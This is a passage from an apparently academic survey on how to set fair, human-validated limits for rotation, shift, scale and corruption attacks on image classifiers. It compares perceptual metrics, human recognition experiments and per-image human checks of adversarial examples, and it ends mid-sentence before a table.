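A single similarity score can set the limit for every transformation only if the same score always means the same amount of visible change. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, tested this for six metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS. They showed people a photograph beside a transformed copy and asked which was the copy. The detection threshold, the change at which people chose correctly 75% of the time, was 3.6 degrees for rotation and 3% for enlargement.

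To put the metrics on the same footing, they used a database of distorted images that people had already rated. From it they worked out the score at which people begin to notice a distortion, and then how much rotation or enlargement produces that score. These are the average results for SSIM on 250 images from each dataset:

| Change | People (photographs) | SSIM, MNIST | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, ImageNet |
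|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.6° | 2.9° | 1.5° | 0.15° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 19% | 5.5% | 0.74% |

On MNIST, the SSIM cut-off roughly matches human judgement for rotation but allows six times as much enlargement as people can detect. On ImageNet, it is much stricter than human judgement for both changes. The same cut-off allows about 19 times as much rotation on digits as on photographs. Part of that gap may come from the extra black margin added around the digits, since SSIM also averages over empty windows. None of the six metrics matched human judgement on all the changes, and the learned metrics were not clearly better than SSIM. This agrees with *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, which cautions against SSIM and neural-network representations as well as pixel distances, based on tests with people.

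Learned metrics can also be misled by changes too small to see. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* starts with a reference image and two candidates, where the metric ranks the same candidate closer as people do. It then makes such changes, which often reverse the metric's ranking without changing people's opinion. This matters most if an attacker can alter individual pixels. An attacker who can only rotate, shift and scale controls just a handful of parameters and has far less room to exploit these errors.

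### Distance along the transformation

Two transformed copies of an object can be at the same pixel distance from the original even if one has only moved slightly and the other has moved a long way and turned. Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show this in *Manitest* with copies that don't overlap the original. Their method still uses pixel distance, but it reaches each copy through a series of small transformations and adds up the distances between neighbouring images.

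With the thin stroke, a shift of ten pixels in one-pixel steps adds up to 10 × 6.32 = 63.2, while a shift of one pixel remains at 6.32. The distance now grows with the shift. In the continuous version, a path γ leads from the unchanged image at time 0 to the transformed image at time 1, and its length is

$$
L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{ds}\, T\big(x, \gamma(s)\big) \right\| ds
$$

The distance to a setting t is the length of the shortest such path. Every image on the path must be a transformed version of x, so the path can't be shortened by passing through blends of two images. This distance also converts degrees, pixels and scale factors to one unit, the amount of change they cause in this particular image.

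Fawzi and Frossard then did without a cut-off. For each image they looked for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's answer, and reported

$$
\Delta(x) = \min_{t} \frac{d(x, t)}{\|x\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(T(x,t)) \ne f(x)
$$

Here d(x, t) is the path distance, and dividing by ‖x‖, the size of the image's pixel values, makes bright and dark images comparable. The one-pixel shift of the thin stroke scores 6.32 / 4.47 = 1.41. The classifier's invariance score is the average over many images, and a higher score means that only a larger transformation changes the classifier's answer.

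Manitest finds the minimum by working outwards over a grid of settings. It runs the classifier at the nearest unvisited setting each time and stops when its answer changes. On MNIST, a small neural network and a method built from fixed filters had similar test errors, 0.7% and 0.8%, but their Manitest scores for shifts differed more, at 1.7 and 2.1.

The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the grid with ManiFool. This method finds the direction in which the classifier's confidence falls fastest, keeps only the part of that direction that a permitted transformation can produce, takes a step, and repeats until the answer changes. With shifts, rotation and scaling together, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per MNIST image and Manitest took 29.5. The average scores were 1.26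 for ManiFool and 1.25 for Manitest. For shifts alone they were 1.68 for ManiFool and 1.54 for Manitest, so ManiFool sometimes misses the smallest fooling transformation and makes the classifier look slightly more robust.

That speed let Kanbak and colleagues test networks on ImageNet. Deeper networks of the same type scored higher, and some of the transformations that fooled the networks were too small to see. They also retrained a CIFAR-10 network on transformed images found by ManiFool. One extra pass through the training data raised its score from 1.13 to 1.78, while random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55.

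Reporting the smallest transformation that fools a network works well when the network is fragile. If rotating a photograph by an amount too small to see changes the network's answer, the true label is clearly unchanged. Fawzi and Frossard found that people could hardly see the transformation in CIFAR-10 images with average or lower scores. The change was obvious in the highest-scoring images. Fawzi and Frossard thought a person would probably still recognise the object in these, but they did not test this.

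As networks improve, the search has to transform images further before the prediction changes, and images with doubtful labels reappear. Manitest and ManiFool count any change in prediction as the classifier's limit, even when a 6 has been rotated into a 9 and the classifier correctly labels it 9. So above a certain score, someone has to check whether the classifier made a mistake or the digit's true label changed.

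### Noticing a change and losing the label

A metric that imitates human vision is often tuned to the point at which people notice a difference. *Learning to Observe* (Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, 2019) sets this just-noticeable difference at 75% correct answers in a two-choice test, halfway between guessing and perfect performance. The 120 observers saw an original photograph next to a copy in which one object was brighter or darker, and had to pick the original, which they could do without knowing what the object was.

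Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, built a metric around such thresholds. They trained a network on images with small transformations at five levels of strength, so that the metric would treat barely visible changes as unimportant. The fourth level corresponds to the just-noticeable difference. They based these levels on known limits of human perception. Comparing them with the attack limits of Engstrom and colleagues for rotation and shift, and of Barbany Mayor for scale, shows how far apart the two standards are:

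| Change | Just-noticeable level in SUSS | Attack limit | Attack limit as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2.3–3.2° | 30° | 9–13 |
| Shift, share of image size | 5–7% | 8.0–10.7% | 1.1–2.1 |
| Enlargement | 2–3% | 40% | 13–20 |

A range that stopped at the just-noticeable level would exclude about nine-tenths of the usual rotation range, including tilts that leave a digit easy to name, but much less of the shift range. The balance between the different kinds of attack would depend on what differences people can detect between two images side by side, which has little to do with when they stop recognising a digit.

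One could set a larger cut-off on the same metric, but the metric wasn't built for that purpose. Seidler and colleagues distinguish perceptual similarity, whether two images show the same thing with some distortion, from semantic similarity, whether their content is alike, and they aim to measure only the first. In one failure case they report, SUSS gave a higher similarity score to two images from different classes than to an image and its own distorted copy. Small but meaningful differences in a shark in the first pair lowered the score less than background differences in the second.

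### Distance-oracle misalignment

Tramèr and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a general objection. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle 𝒪 if it satisfies the following condition for every image x and every pair of images x₁ and x₂:

$$
\mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \ \text{and}\ \mathcal{O}(x_2) \ne \mathcal{O}(x)
\quad \Longrightarrow \quad
d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)
$$

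A distance is misaligned unless every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with another label or none. Pixel distance is misaligned for the 1 drawn with a thin stroke, because the empty image is closer to it than the shifted 1 is. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at a pixel distance of 19. When they added random noise at the same distance to the original photograph, the noise was invisible.

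If the distance is misaligned for an image, no cut-off can separate the images that keep its label from those that don't. Let x₂ be the closest image with a different label, and x₁ an image that keeps the label but is further away than x₂. A cut-off small enough to exclude x₂ also excludes x₁, so a classifier can pass the test and still fail on an image that people read easily. If the cut-off is large enough to include x₁, it also includes x₂, and the test counts the correct label for x₂ as an error.

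A better metric might seem to be the answer. But Tramèr and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof turns the distance into a classifier:

1. Suppose that someone has an aligned distance d. Choose one labelled example from each class, which for digits means ten images.
2. Take a new image x that shows some digit, and compute its distance to each of the ten examples.
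3. One of the examples has the same label as x, although nobody yet knows which. Alignment guarantees that this example is closer to x than the other nine.
4. Give x the label of the closest example. This label is always correct.

Ten examples and a distance formula would therefore be enough to recognize digits perfectly, with no further training. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a crude but aligned distance, which is 0 if two images have the same label and 1 if they don't.

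The lemma makes the metric view circular if the view requires a fully aligned metric. The metric is meant for testing imperfect classifiers fairly, but anyone who had such a metric could use it to label the images and would not need those classifiers.

### A metric for one narrow family

Alignment requires every 4, in any handwriting and any position, to be closer to a given 4 than any 9 is. Setting a parameter range requires less, because the metric only has to separate the rotated, shifted and scaled versions of x that keep their label from those that lose it. The nearest-neighbour proof doesn't apply to this smaller task, because it depends on distances between x and unrelated examples of every class, which the task doesn't use.

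A range is perceptually valid if every setting below the cut-off keeps the true label clear to humans, even if the range leaves out some readable images. A metric that is misaligned with human perception can therefore still define a fair attack if the cut-off is low enough, but the attack will be a weaker test.

Measurements by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues give this reply some support. On MNIST, the rotation threshold was 2.9 degrees for SSIM and 4.0 for PerceptNet, a network modelled on the early stages of human vision, both close to the human threshold of 3.6. PerceptNet also matched the human threshold on CIFAR-10, at 3.6 degrees. On ImageNet, though, both metrics' rotation thresholds were below a quarter of a degree, and even on MNIST both allowed far more enlargement than people can detect. Because these thresholds measure when a change becomes noticeable, they show only that a metric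 can track human vision within a narrow family of transformations, and leave open whether it can track recognition.

A metric's usefulness also depends on how many parameters the attack has. With rotation alone, the path distance of Fawzi and Frossard increases with the angle up to a half-turn, so a cut-off on the distance is equivalent to a separate angle limit for each image. With rotation, shift and scale together, the metric also determines how many degrees of rotation count as much as a given shift in pixels or percentage change in size, which a box of separate parameter ranges does not. But the metric can't show where a digit stops being readable, since a half-turn makes a 6 look like a 9 and leaves a 0 readable as a 0. The cut-off has to be based on human judgments. Hu and colleagues, for example, set the limit for their visual-change score by measuring human recognition.

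## Ranges measured from human recognition tests

Researchers can measure where people stop recognising an image by showing them altered versions, asking what is in them, and ending the range where the answers start to go wrong. Picking an angle by eye or a cut-off on a metric is only a guess at that point. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned recognition tests into a procedure for setting testable requirements for vision software in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Their principle is that a change in the image that does not affect a human's decision should not affect the software's. They call the amount of change that people can cope with the human-tolerated range.

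### Car or not car

Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from two software collections. They kept those that matched a checklist of hazards for computer vision and could vary continuously, which left 31. From these they chose eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and two kinds of colour change. For each one they ran the same experiment on ImageNet photographs:

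1. Draw a photograph and a transformation setting at random, and apply the setting. Repeat until there are 1,000 pairs of original and altered images.
2. Show a participant one image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that cuts off further visual processing.
3. Ask whether the image showed a car or not.
4. Collect answers from five different people for every image, original or altered.

No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. The altered images received 8 × 1,000 × 5 = 40,000 answers, and the originals received another 40,000. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Hu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a qualification test or a sanity check. They ran a second experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

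In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people each image only briefly to make the comparison with networks fairer, since standard networks process an image in a single forward pass. The limits they measured therefore apply to recognition at a glance, and people with more time may tolerate more distortion.

The viewers don't know the right answer in advance, and they name a single image, so the experiment tests recognition and not similarity.

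### The visual-change score

The same setting can have opposite effects on different photographs. Brightening a dark picture makes a car easier to see, while brightening a picture that is already bright makes it harder. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the change in each image with a score, Δᵥ, built from two existing metrics of image quality:

$$
\Delta_v(x,x') =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x') = \infty \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\
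1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite when the change is too faint for people to see. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much information a viewer can extract from the altered image, relative to the original. It is 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 if the change improves the picture. The score is therefore 0 for changes that are invisible or helpful, and approaches 1 as the visual information disappears.

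In one example, a brightened photograph of a car scores 0.507 and a blurred copy of the same photograph scores 0.985. People can still see the car in both, but ResNet-50, a widely used network, did not recognise it in the blurred copy.

### From answers to a threshold

To find the end of the range, Hu and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and sorted the image pairs into them. They computed human accuracy in each interval and smoothed the results to reduce the influence of outliers. They then applied a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of accuracy this low if people recognized these images as well as the originals. The range ends where accuracy drops significantly, at the usual 5% level.

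The formula printed for this last step does not match that description, because it selects the smallest score at which the probability is 0.05 or more. Where people do as well as before, the probability is around one half, so the formula would end every range at the first interval. The published thresholds make sense only if the range ends at the first significant drop, as the text describes.

There are two thresholds for each transformation because there are two requirements. Correctness-preservation concerns accuracy. With y as the label of the original image, a classifier f must satisfy

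$$
\Pr\big[f(x') = y \mid \Delta_v(x,x') \le t_c\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big]
$$

The model must be as accurate on images altered within the human-tolerated range as on the originals. The threshold t_c is the score at which human accuracy begins to fall.

Prediction-preservation concerns consistency, and can be checked without labels:

$$
\Pr\big[f(x') = f(x) \mid \Delta_v(x,x') \le t_p\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[f(x') = f(x) \mid \Delta_v(x,x') \le \varepsilon\big]
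$$

The classifier must keep its answer as often across the whole range as it does on barely altered images. Hu and colleagues use this baseline because perfect agreement could be impossible to achieve. A very small change, ε, defines "barely altered", and in the human data the least altered 5% of pairs scored below it. The threshold t_p is the score at which people's answers to the altered and original images begin to agree less often. Nobody saw both versions of an image, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between people rather than from the transformation.

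### Thresholds for two datasets

These are the thresholds for recognising cars. The first number in each cell is t_c, for correctness, and the second is t_p, for consistency.

| Transformation | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
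| Defocus blur | 0.98 / 0.94 | Not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 / 0.91 | Not tested |
| RGB change | 0.82 / 0.67 | Not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 / 0.48 | Not tested |

Most of the ImageNet thresholds are above 0.8, so people can still recognize a car after a photograph has lost most of its visual information by this measure.

For all four transformations tested on both datasets, people tolerated less change in CIFAR-10 images than in ImageNet images before their accuracy fell, probably because a 32×32-pixel image has little detail to lose. The gap is largest for JPEG compression, where the threshold is 0.60 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for ImageNet. For frost, the thresholds are 0.61 and 0.84, so applying the ImageNet limit to CIFAR-10 would let an attack use images that people already misread. Hu and colleagues say that the thresholds apply only to the task and kind of images tested.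 This counts against using the same scale and shear limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, as Barbany Mayor did.

The consistency thresholds are harder to interpret. For contrast, the threshold is 0.28 for ImageNet and 0.86 for CIFAR-10, so by this measure people seem to tolerate far less change in the larger, sharper photographs. Consistency can fail before accuracy does if similar numbers of answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. But a gap this large may also be partly noise, and the paper gives no margin of error for any threshold. Its brightness thresholds for ImageNet also differ between the table (0.87 and 0.87) and the text (0.80 and 0.86).

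Hu and colleagues checked whether the results depended on which ImageNet photographs they used. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the accuracy curves matched the curve for the full set within the confidence intervals. This is reassuring but not a strong test, because both subsets come from the full set and share at least a third of their images.

### Benchmarks and models held to the human range

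ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are standard collections of artificially corrupted images, with five preset strengths for each corruption. Hu and colleagues compared these ranges with the ranges humans tolerate. Brightness went beyond the human range in both collections, as did frost in CIFAR-10-C. Noise, blur and frost in ImageNet-C stopped short of the human limit, as did contrast and JPEG compression in CIFAR-10-C. A benchmark that goes too far can penalise a model for misreading images that people also misread, and one that stops short leaves out images that people read easily but a model might not.

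They also tested 13 image classifiers on car recognition, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy within the human range fell by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, and both extremes were for contrast. On ImageNet, it fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

The ImageNet failures are due as much to the test as to the models. A model passes if its fall in accuracy plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of that estimate is zero or less. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, the fall was 0.45 points and the standard deviation 0.61, so the total was 1.45. With the same uncertainty, it would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, but it was already right on 99.53% of the originals, which left less than half a point to gain. The failures therefore leave open whether these models meet the requirement.

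Most of the same researchers later repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on 14 corruptions, again for 200 milliseconds, but with 16 categories to choose from. They dropped the single threshold and averaged accuracy over the whole scale of visual change:

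$$
\mathcal{R}_a = \int_0^1 s_a(v)\, dv
$$

Here s_a(v) is the accuracy on images whose score is v. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point. None of the 21 networks, which dated from 2023 or earlier, matched human accuracy over the whole scale, though the best beat people on very noisy images. Shen and colleagues also found that people coped about equally well with four kinds of noise, and about equally well with five kinds of blur. One set of human answers can therefore serve for several transformations, so the method needs fewer human tests.

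### Why the score does not cover rotation

None of the eight transformations in the first study or the 14 in the second moves anything in the picture, because of a limit of the VIF score. VIF suits changes that locally weaken the image signal or add noise to it, such as blur, noise and changes of brightness or colour. Shen and colleagues say that it covers only pixel-level corruption and that geometric changes will need a different metric.

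Like SSIM, VIF compares the same positions in both images, so a small shift can count as a large loss of information even though the viewer has lost none. The published thresholds, such as 0.84 for frost, therefore cannot be converted into limits on rotation, shift or scale.

This gap remains in an extension of the method to object detection, in which software must also locate each object. *Reliability Requirements* describes the extension, which runs the same binomial tests separately for two kinds of error and uses the narrower of the two ranges as the limit. The experiments again used only frost and brightness, according to *Download DecompoVision*, the guide to the extension's software.

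### Fewer participants, wider ranges

A range that ends at the first statistically significant drop in human accuracy depends on the number of participants as well as on how well they recognized the images. A small experiment can miss a real drop, so the range extends past it.

Suppose people name 95% of upright images correctly, and a rotation experiment finds the accuracies in the first two columns below. The figures are invented, but the test results follow from the binomial distribution. With 50 answers per interval, accuracy must fall to 88% before the drop is significant. With 200 answers, 92% is enough, and with 1,000 answers, about 94%.

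| Rotation | Accuracy | 50 answers | 200 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35° | 94.5% | No significant drop | No significant drop | No significant drop |
| 35–40° | 93% | No significant drop | No significant drop | Significant drop |
| 40–45° | 91% | No significant drop | Significant drop | Significant drop |
| 45–50° | 86% | Significant drop | Significant drop | Significant drop |
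| Resulting limit | | 45° | 40° | 35° |

People see equally well in all three experiments, but the experiment with the fewest participants allows the attack 10 more degrees of rotation. A researcher who wants a strong attack therefore has no incentive to recruit more participants.

The choice of statistical test can matter as much as the number of people tested. *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* describes an experiment in which 20 people viewed objects for about 118 milliseconds, either in their usual orientation or rotated in the picture plane. Accuracy was 86% for the usual orientation and 83% for the rotated objects. The difference was not significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.087). It would be significant in a one-sided test, the kind that Hu and colleagues use, because that halves the p-value to about 0.044. People would then count as tolerating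 the rotation under the two-sided test but not under the one-sided test.

Reversing the burden of proof would remove the incentive to run small experiments. The researcher would first set the largest acceptable fall in accuracy, for example two points, and then include an interval in the range only if the data rule out a larger fall. Data from few participants rule out little, so the range would be narrow. Recruiting more people could only help widen it.

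### An average against an attacker who chooses

The human-tolerated range guarantees only that average accuracy does not fall noticeably, which is much weaker than the validity condition. About a tenth of MNIST digits are 6s, so if a tenth of the 6s became unreadable at some angle, average accuracy would drop by about one point, from 95% to 94%. In the example above, that drop would not be statistically significant even with 1,000 answers.

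This trade-off is reasonable for Hu and colleagues' purpose. They say they are interested in typical cases, not corner cases, and their requirements apply to a model's average accuracy over randomly drawn settings. A few unreadable images, which people would also misread, have little effect on that average.

A human-tolerated range that is fair for random testing can be unfair as an attack budget, because an adversarial attack can try many settings on each image. Suppose that 2% of the settings in a range make a typical image unreadable. A test with one random setting per image would then include about 2% unreadable images. With ten random settings per image, the chance that at least one makes the image unreadable is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and with 775 it is practically certain. The attack may well select such a setting if there is one, so the range becomes less fair as the attack gets more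 thorough.

The five answers per image could reveal some of these cases. If nobody misreads the original image but four of five viewers misread the altered version, the altered image's label is in doubt, whatever the average for its interval. Hu and colleagues did not use the answers this way because they needed only averages to set their thresholds.

### What people can do with turned and resized objects

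Other researchers have measured how well people recognise objects after geometric changes, mostly to study human vision. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) came closest to testing an attack's full range in *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder*. They rendered images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals from three-dimensional models and varied size, position, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth, which shows the object from another side. The highest of four levels of variation allowed changes of up to 60% in size and position and rotations of up to 90 degrees. Participants saw each image for 25 milliseconds and chose one of the four categories.

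On a plain grey background, with no rotation in depth, accuracy stayed at around 95% at every level. These images combined rotation, shift and scaling, as an attack can, and each change could go well beyond Barbany Mayor's limits of 30 degrees, 3 pixels and a scale of 0.6 to 1.4. This is the best human evidence for such limits, and it supports them for objects that are easy to tell apart. On natural backgrounds, accuracy fell substantially at the higher levels, though it fell least when the objects did not rotate in depth. Rotation in depth was by far the hardest change to cope with, followed by size, rotation in the picture plane and position.

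The experiment still doesn't show how far an image can be transformed before people stop recognizing it. Kheradpisheh and colleagues drew each setting at random from the whole range, so at the highest level half of the rotations were under 45 degrees. Average accuracy could therefore be good even if accuracy was poor near the ends of the range, where the transformations that attacks find tend to be. Four categories as different as a ship and an animal are also easier to tell apart than ten handwritten digits.

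Geirhos and colleagues tested rotation in a laboratory as one of 12 image manipulations, with 16 categories and five or six observers in nearly every experiment. People recognized rotated images clearly better than the three networks of that time. But the study used only rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so it has no data for the angles between 0 and 90, where an attack's limit would lie.

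Lawson and Jolicoeur (2003), in *Recognition thresholds for plane-rotated pictures of familiar objects*, showed 42 people line drawings rotated by 0 to 180 degrees in finer steps of 30 degrees. They made each display slightly longer until the viewer picked the right name from a list of 126. People needed longer displays to recognize rotated drawings, but the difficulty did not increase linearly with the angle. In earlier data from 14 of these participants, performance at 30, 90, 150 and 180 degrees was better than a line through the results for 0, 60 and 120 degrees would predict. An experiment with 60-degree steps could therefore misplace the limit.

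None of these studies used MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, and none identified the angle, shift or scale at which recognition begins to fail. The only measured ranges are for corruptions such as frost and blur, while the ranges for rotation, shift and scale still come from inspection.

### How the procedure would run for rotation

Adapting the method of Hu and colleagues to rotation requires few changes, because an angle already is a scale that runs from no change to a large one. For MNIST it could go as follows:

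1. Draw a digit and an angle between −90 and 90 degrees at random, and rotate the digit with the same software that the attack uses, so that viewers see the same blurring.
2. Show the result briefly and ask which of the ten digits it is, with "no clear answer" as an eleventh option. A question with two answers, such as "6 or not 6", would miss confusions among the other nine digits.
3. Show each participant a given digit at one angle only.
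4. Sort the answers into intervals of 5 degrees, with left and right turns kept apart because handwriting often leans to one side.
5. Compare accuracy in each interval with accuracy on unrotated digits, and end the range before the first interval in which the data cannot rule out a fall of more than two points.
6. Near that limit, check for individual digits that most of their viewers misread, and narrow the range if there are any.

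The third step matters because people who have recognised an object once find it easier to recognise at other angles. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) gives this as the reason human accuracy is hard to measure as a function of rotation for real objects. Lawson and Jolicoeur avoided the problem by spreading the angles over many people, but an experiment designed this way cannot show how one person's recognition of one image changes with the angle.

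Using the angle also gives up an advantage of the visual-change score, which puts every setting of a transformation on one scale even when it has several parameters. When images are shifted and scaled as well as rotated, no single parameter can be used to sort them. Limits measured separately for each parameter would probably be too wide for an attack that combines them, since Kheradpisheh and colleagues found that, on natural backgrounds, people did considerably better when one of the four kinds of variation was absent.

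One solution is to choose the proportions of the box in advance and measure only its size. Let λ be a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies every limit. At λ = 0.5, a box of 30 degrees and 3 pixels shrinks to 15 degrees and 1.5 pixels. Participants would see images from the faces and corners of each box, where at least one parameter is at its limit, and the largest λ at which they still recognize the images would set the range. This reduces the problem to a single scale and tests the limit cases directly, but researchers still have to decide how many degrees of rotation go with each pixel of shift.

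## Human checking of each adversarial image instead of a fixed range

Inspection, metrics and recognition tests are all ways to fix the range before the attack runs. Another approach is to let the attack change the image freely, show people the result, and count an error only if they still give the image its original label. The range then doesn't have to preserve the label of every image, because people check each adversarial image before it counts as an error. They also have fewer images to check, because the attack returns only one per digit. For the MNIST test set, that is at most 10,000 images, compared with 7.75 million in the full grid of rotations and shifts.

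### An attacker without a range

The idea goes back to two papers from 2018. Gilmer and colleagues made the best argument for it, which is that real attackers are not confined to a fixed parameter range. Spammers often make an image from scratch to get past a filter, so there is no original to measure it against. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which rotates it past a limit such as 30 degrees. These attackers are limited by the purpose of the finished image, not by an angle or a distance. A troll's upload, for example, must still contain the banned content.

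A fixed limit can also make a classifier look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best-defended MNIST network of the time, which nobody had broken within its pixel limit. They changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit and the pixels close to it alone. The network got every image wrong, although the digits were still readable.

The argument against a fixed range is weaker when the concern is a tilted camera rather than an attacker, because data on how cameras tilt can supply a range. Complete freedom also makes the attacker's task too easy, since an attacker who may choose the starting image can submit an ordinary photograph that the classifier already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It requires no transformation and succeeds against every classifier with a non-zero error rate.

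### Rules for a contest without limits

Brown and colleagues designed their bird-or-bicycle contest around this problem. The classifier may abstain, and only a confident wrong answer counts against it. To stop it from abstaining on everything, it must answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. Attackers receive the classifier's code and may submit any image at all. Human judges have to decide each submission's true label because it isn't derived from an image that already has one. A defender who finds an accepted image ambiguous can appeal to a review board. The defender whose classifier is the first to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money.

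The judges' instructions are stricter than the validity condition. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the picture and must not run out of the frame. If an attacker shrinks a bicycle that fills the frame to 0.7 of its width and height, it covers only 49% of the picture, and the judges must reject the image even though the bicycle is still easy to recognize. The instructions therefore limit scale and shift without setting a parameter range.

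### Three parameters and eleven volunteers

Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, applied human checks to a geometric attack. It takes three points A, B and C on the border of the image and pulls each of them towards the centre m:

$$
a = m + \alpha(A - m), \qquad b = m + \beta(B - m), \qquad c = m + \gamma(C - m)
$$

At a factor of 1 a point stays where it is, and at 0.5 it moves halfway to the centre. The attack derives three more pairs of points from these and computes a homography, the transformation that relates two views of a flat surface from different camera positions. Equal factors only shrink the picture, while unequal ones can also turn, slant or tilt it away from the viewer.

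The search looks for factors that fool both the classifier and a second network that learns to tell altered images from originals. On MNIST, it cut one network's accuracy from 99% to 7%. On SVHN, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs of house numbers, it cut the accuracy of two networks from above 92% to about 9%.

To check whether people still saw the original digits, Naderi and colleagues altered 100 images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, ten per digit in each dataset, and showed each altered image to 11 volunteers. The volunteers chose a digit, or "X" if the image did not look close to any digit. The majority chose the original digit for 98% of the MNIST images and 89% of the SVHN images.

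Each per-class result comes from ten images. On MNIST, the majority got all of the 0s, 2s, 5s and 7s right, and nine of the 1s. On SVHN, the majority got all of the 2s and 5s right, nine each of the 0s and 1s, and seven of the 7s. The other six SVHN failures were among the 3s, 4s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Naderi and colleagues give no human score for the unaltered SVHN house numbers, which are often blurred, so the attack may not have caused all 11 failures.

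The check still makes the robustness result much more convincing. The networks were wrong on about 91 of every 100 altered house numbers. Even if all 11 images that lost their label were among those errors, about 80 errors would remain on images that people could read.

The attack still limits all three factors to a range, from 0.2 to 1. At 0.2, a 20-pixel digit would be 4 pixels tall. The search usually stopped at much larger factors, averaging about 0.6 on both digit datasets.

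Naderi and colleagues also attacked Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet, but left them out of the human study because digits are less ambiguous and easier for people to judge. This was practical, but it meant that people checked the images whose labels were least in doubt. The attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 15%, and nobody established how many of those images were still recognisable.

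### A valid image with the wrong label

The "X" option separates two ways an image can lose its label, which Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured separately in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task, and its label preserved if that label is the original one. In a fair attack, the image must meet both conditions, so a 6 that has turned into a clear 9 doesn't count, although they would call it valid.

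Riccio and Tonella studied five test generators, programs that produce images a classifier gets wrong. They started every digit image from a 5 and every ImageNet image from a pizza. Two people then labelled each result, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of valid images, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

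| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Internal code of an image generator | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outlines of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | Not tested |

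On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. In the clearest case, people accepted 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, 5. Checking only whether an image showed a house number would therefore have let through many images whose label had changed.

On ImageNet, the average was 93% and the lowest was 83%. That 83% is five images out of six, because Riccio and Tonella generated only 20 pictures per program and the viewers agreed on only half of Sinvad's. The gap between the datasets may also come from the starting classes, since a few strokes turn a 5 into a 3 or a 6, while no other class looks that similar to a pizza.

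### Pizzas and teddy bears

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) later compared three kinds of image generator on two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy bear, with the help of 364 assessors. One generator was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. Of its valid pizza pictures, 86% to 93% kept their label, depending on how strongly the search altered them. Only 49% to 56% of its valid teddy-bear pictures did, although people judged more than 90% of the teddy-bear pictures valid.

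The class is only part of the explanation. With an older kind of generator, a GAN (generative adversarial network), about half of the valid pizza images lost their label too. The label-preservation rate therefore depends on the combination of class and method, and a rate measured on pizzas is weak evidence about teddy bears.

The counts for the diffusion model, at the stronger of the two settings, show how many apparent errors survive both checks:

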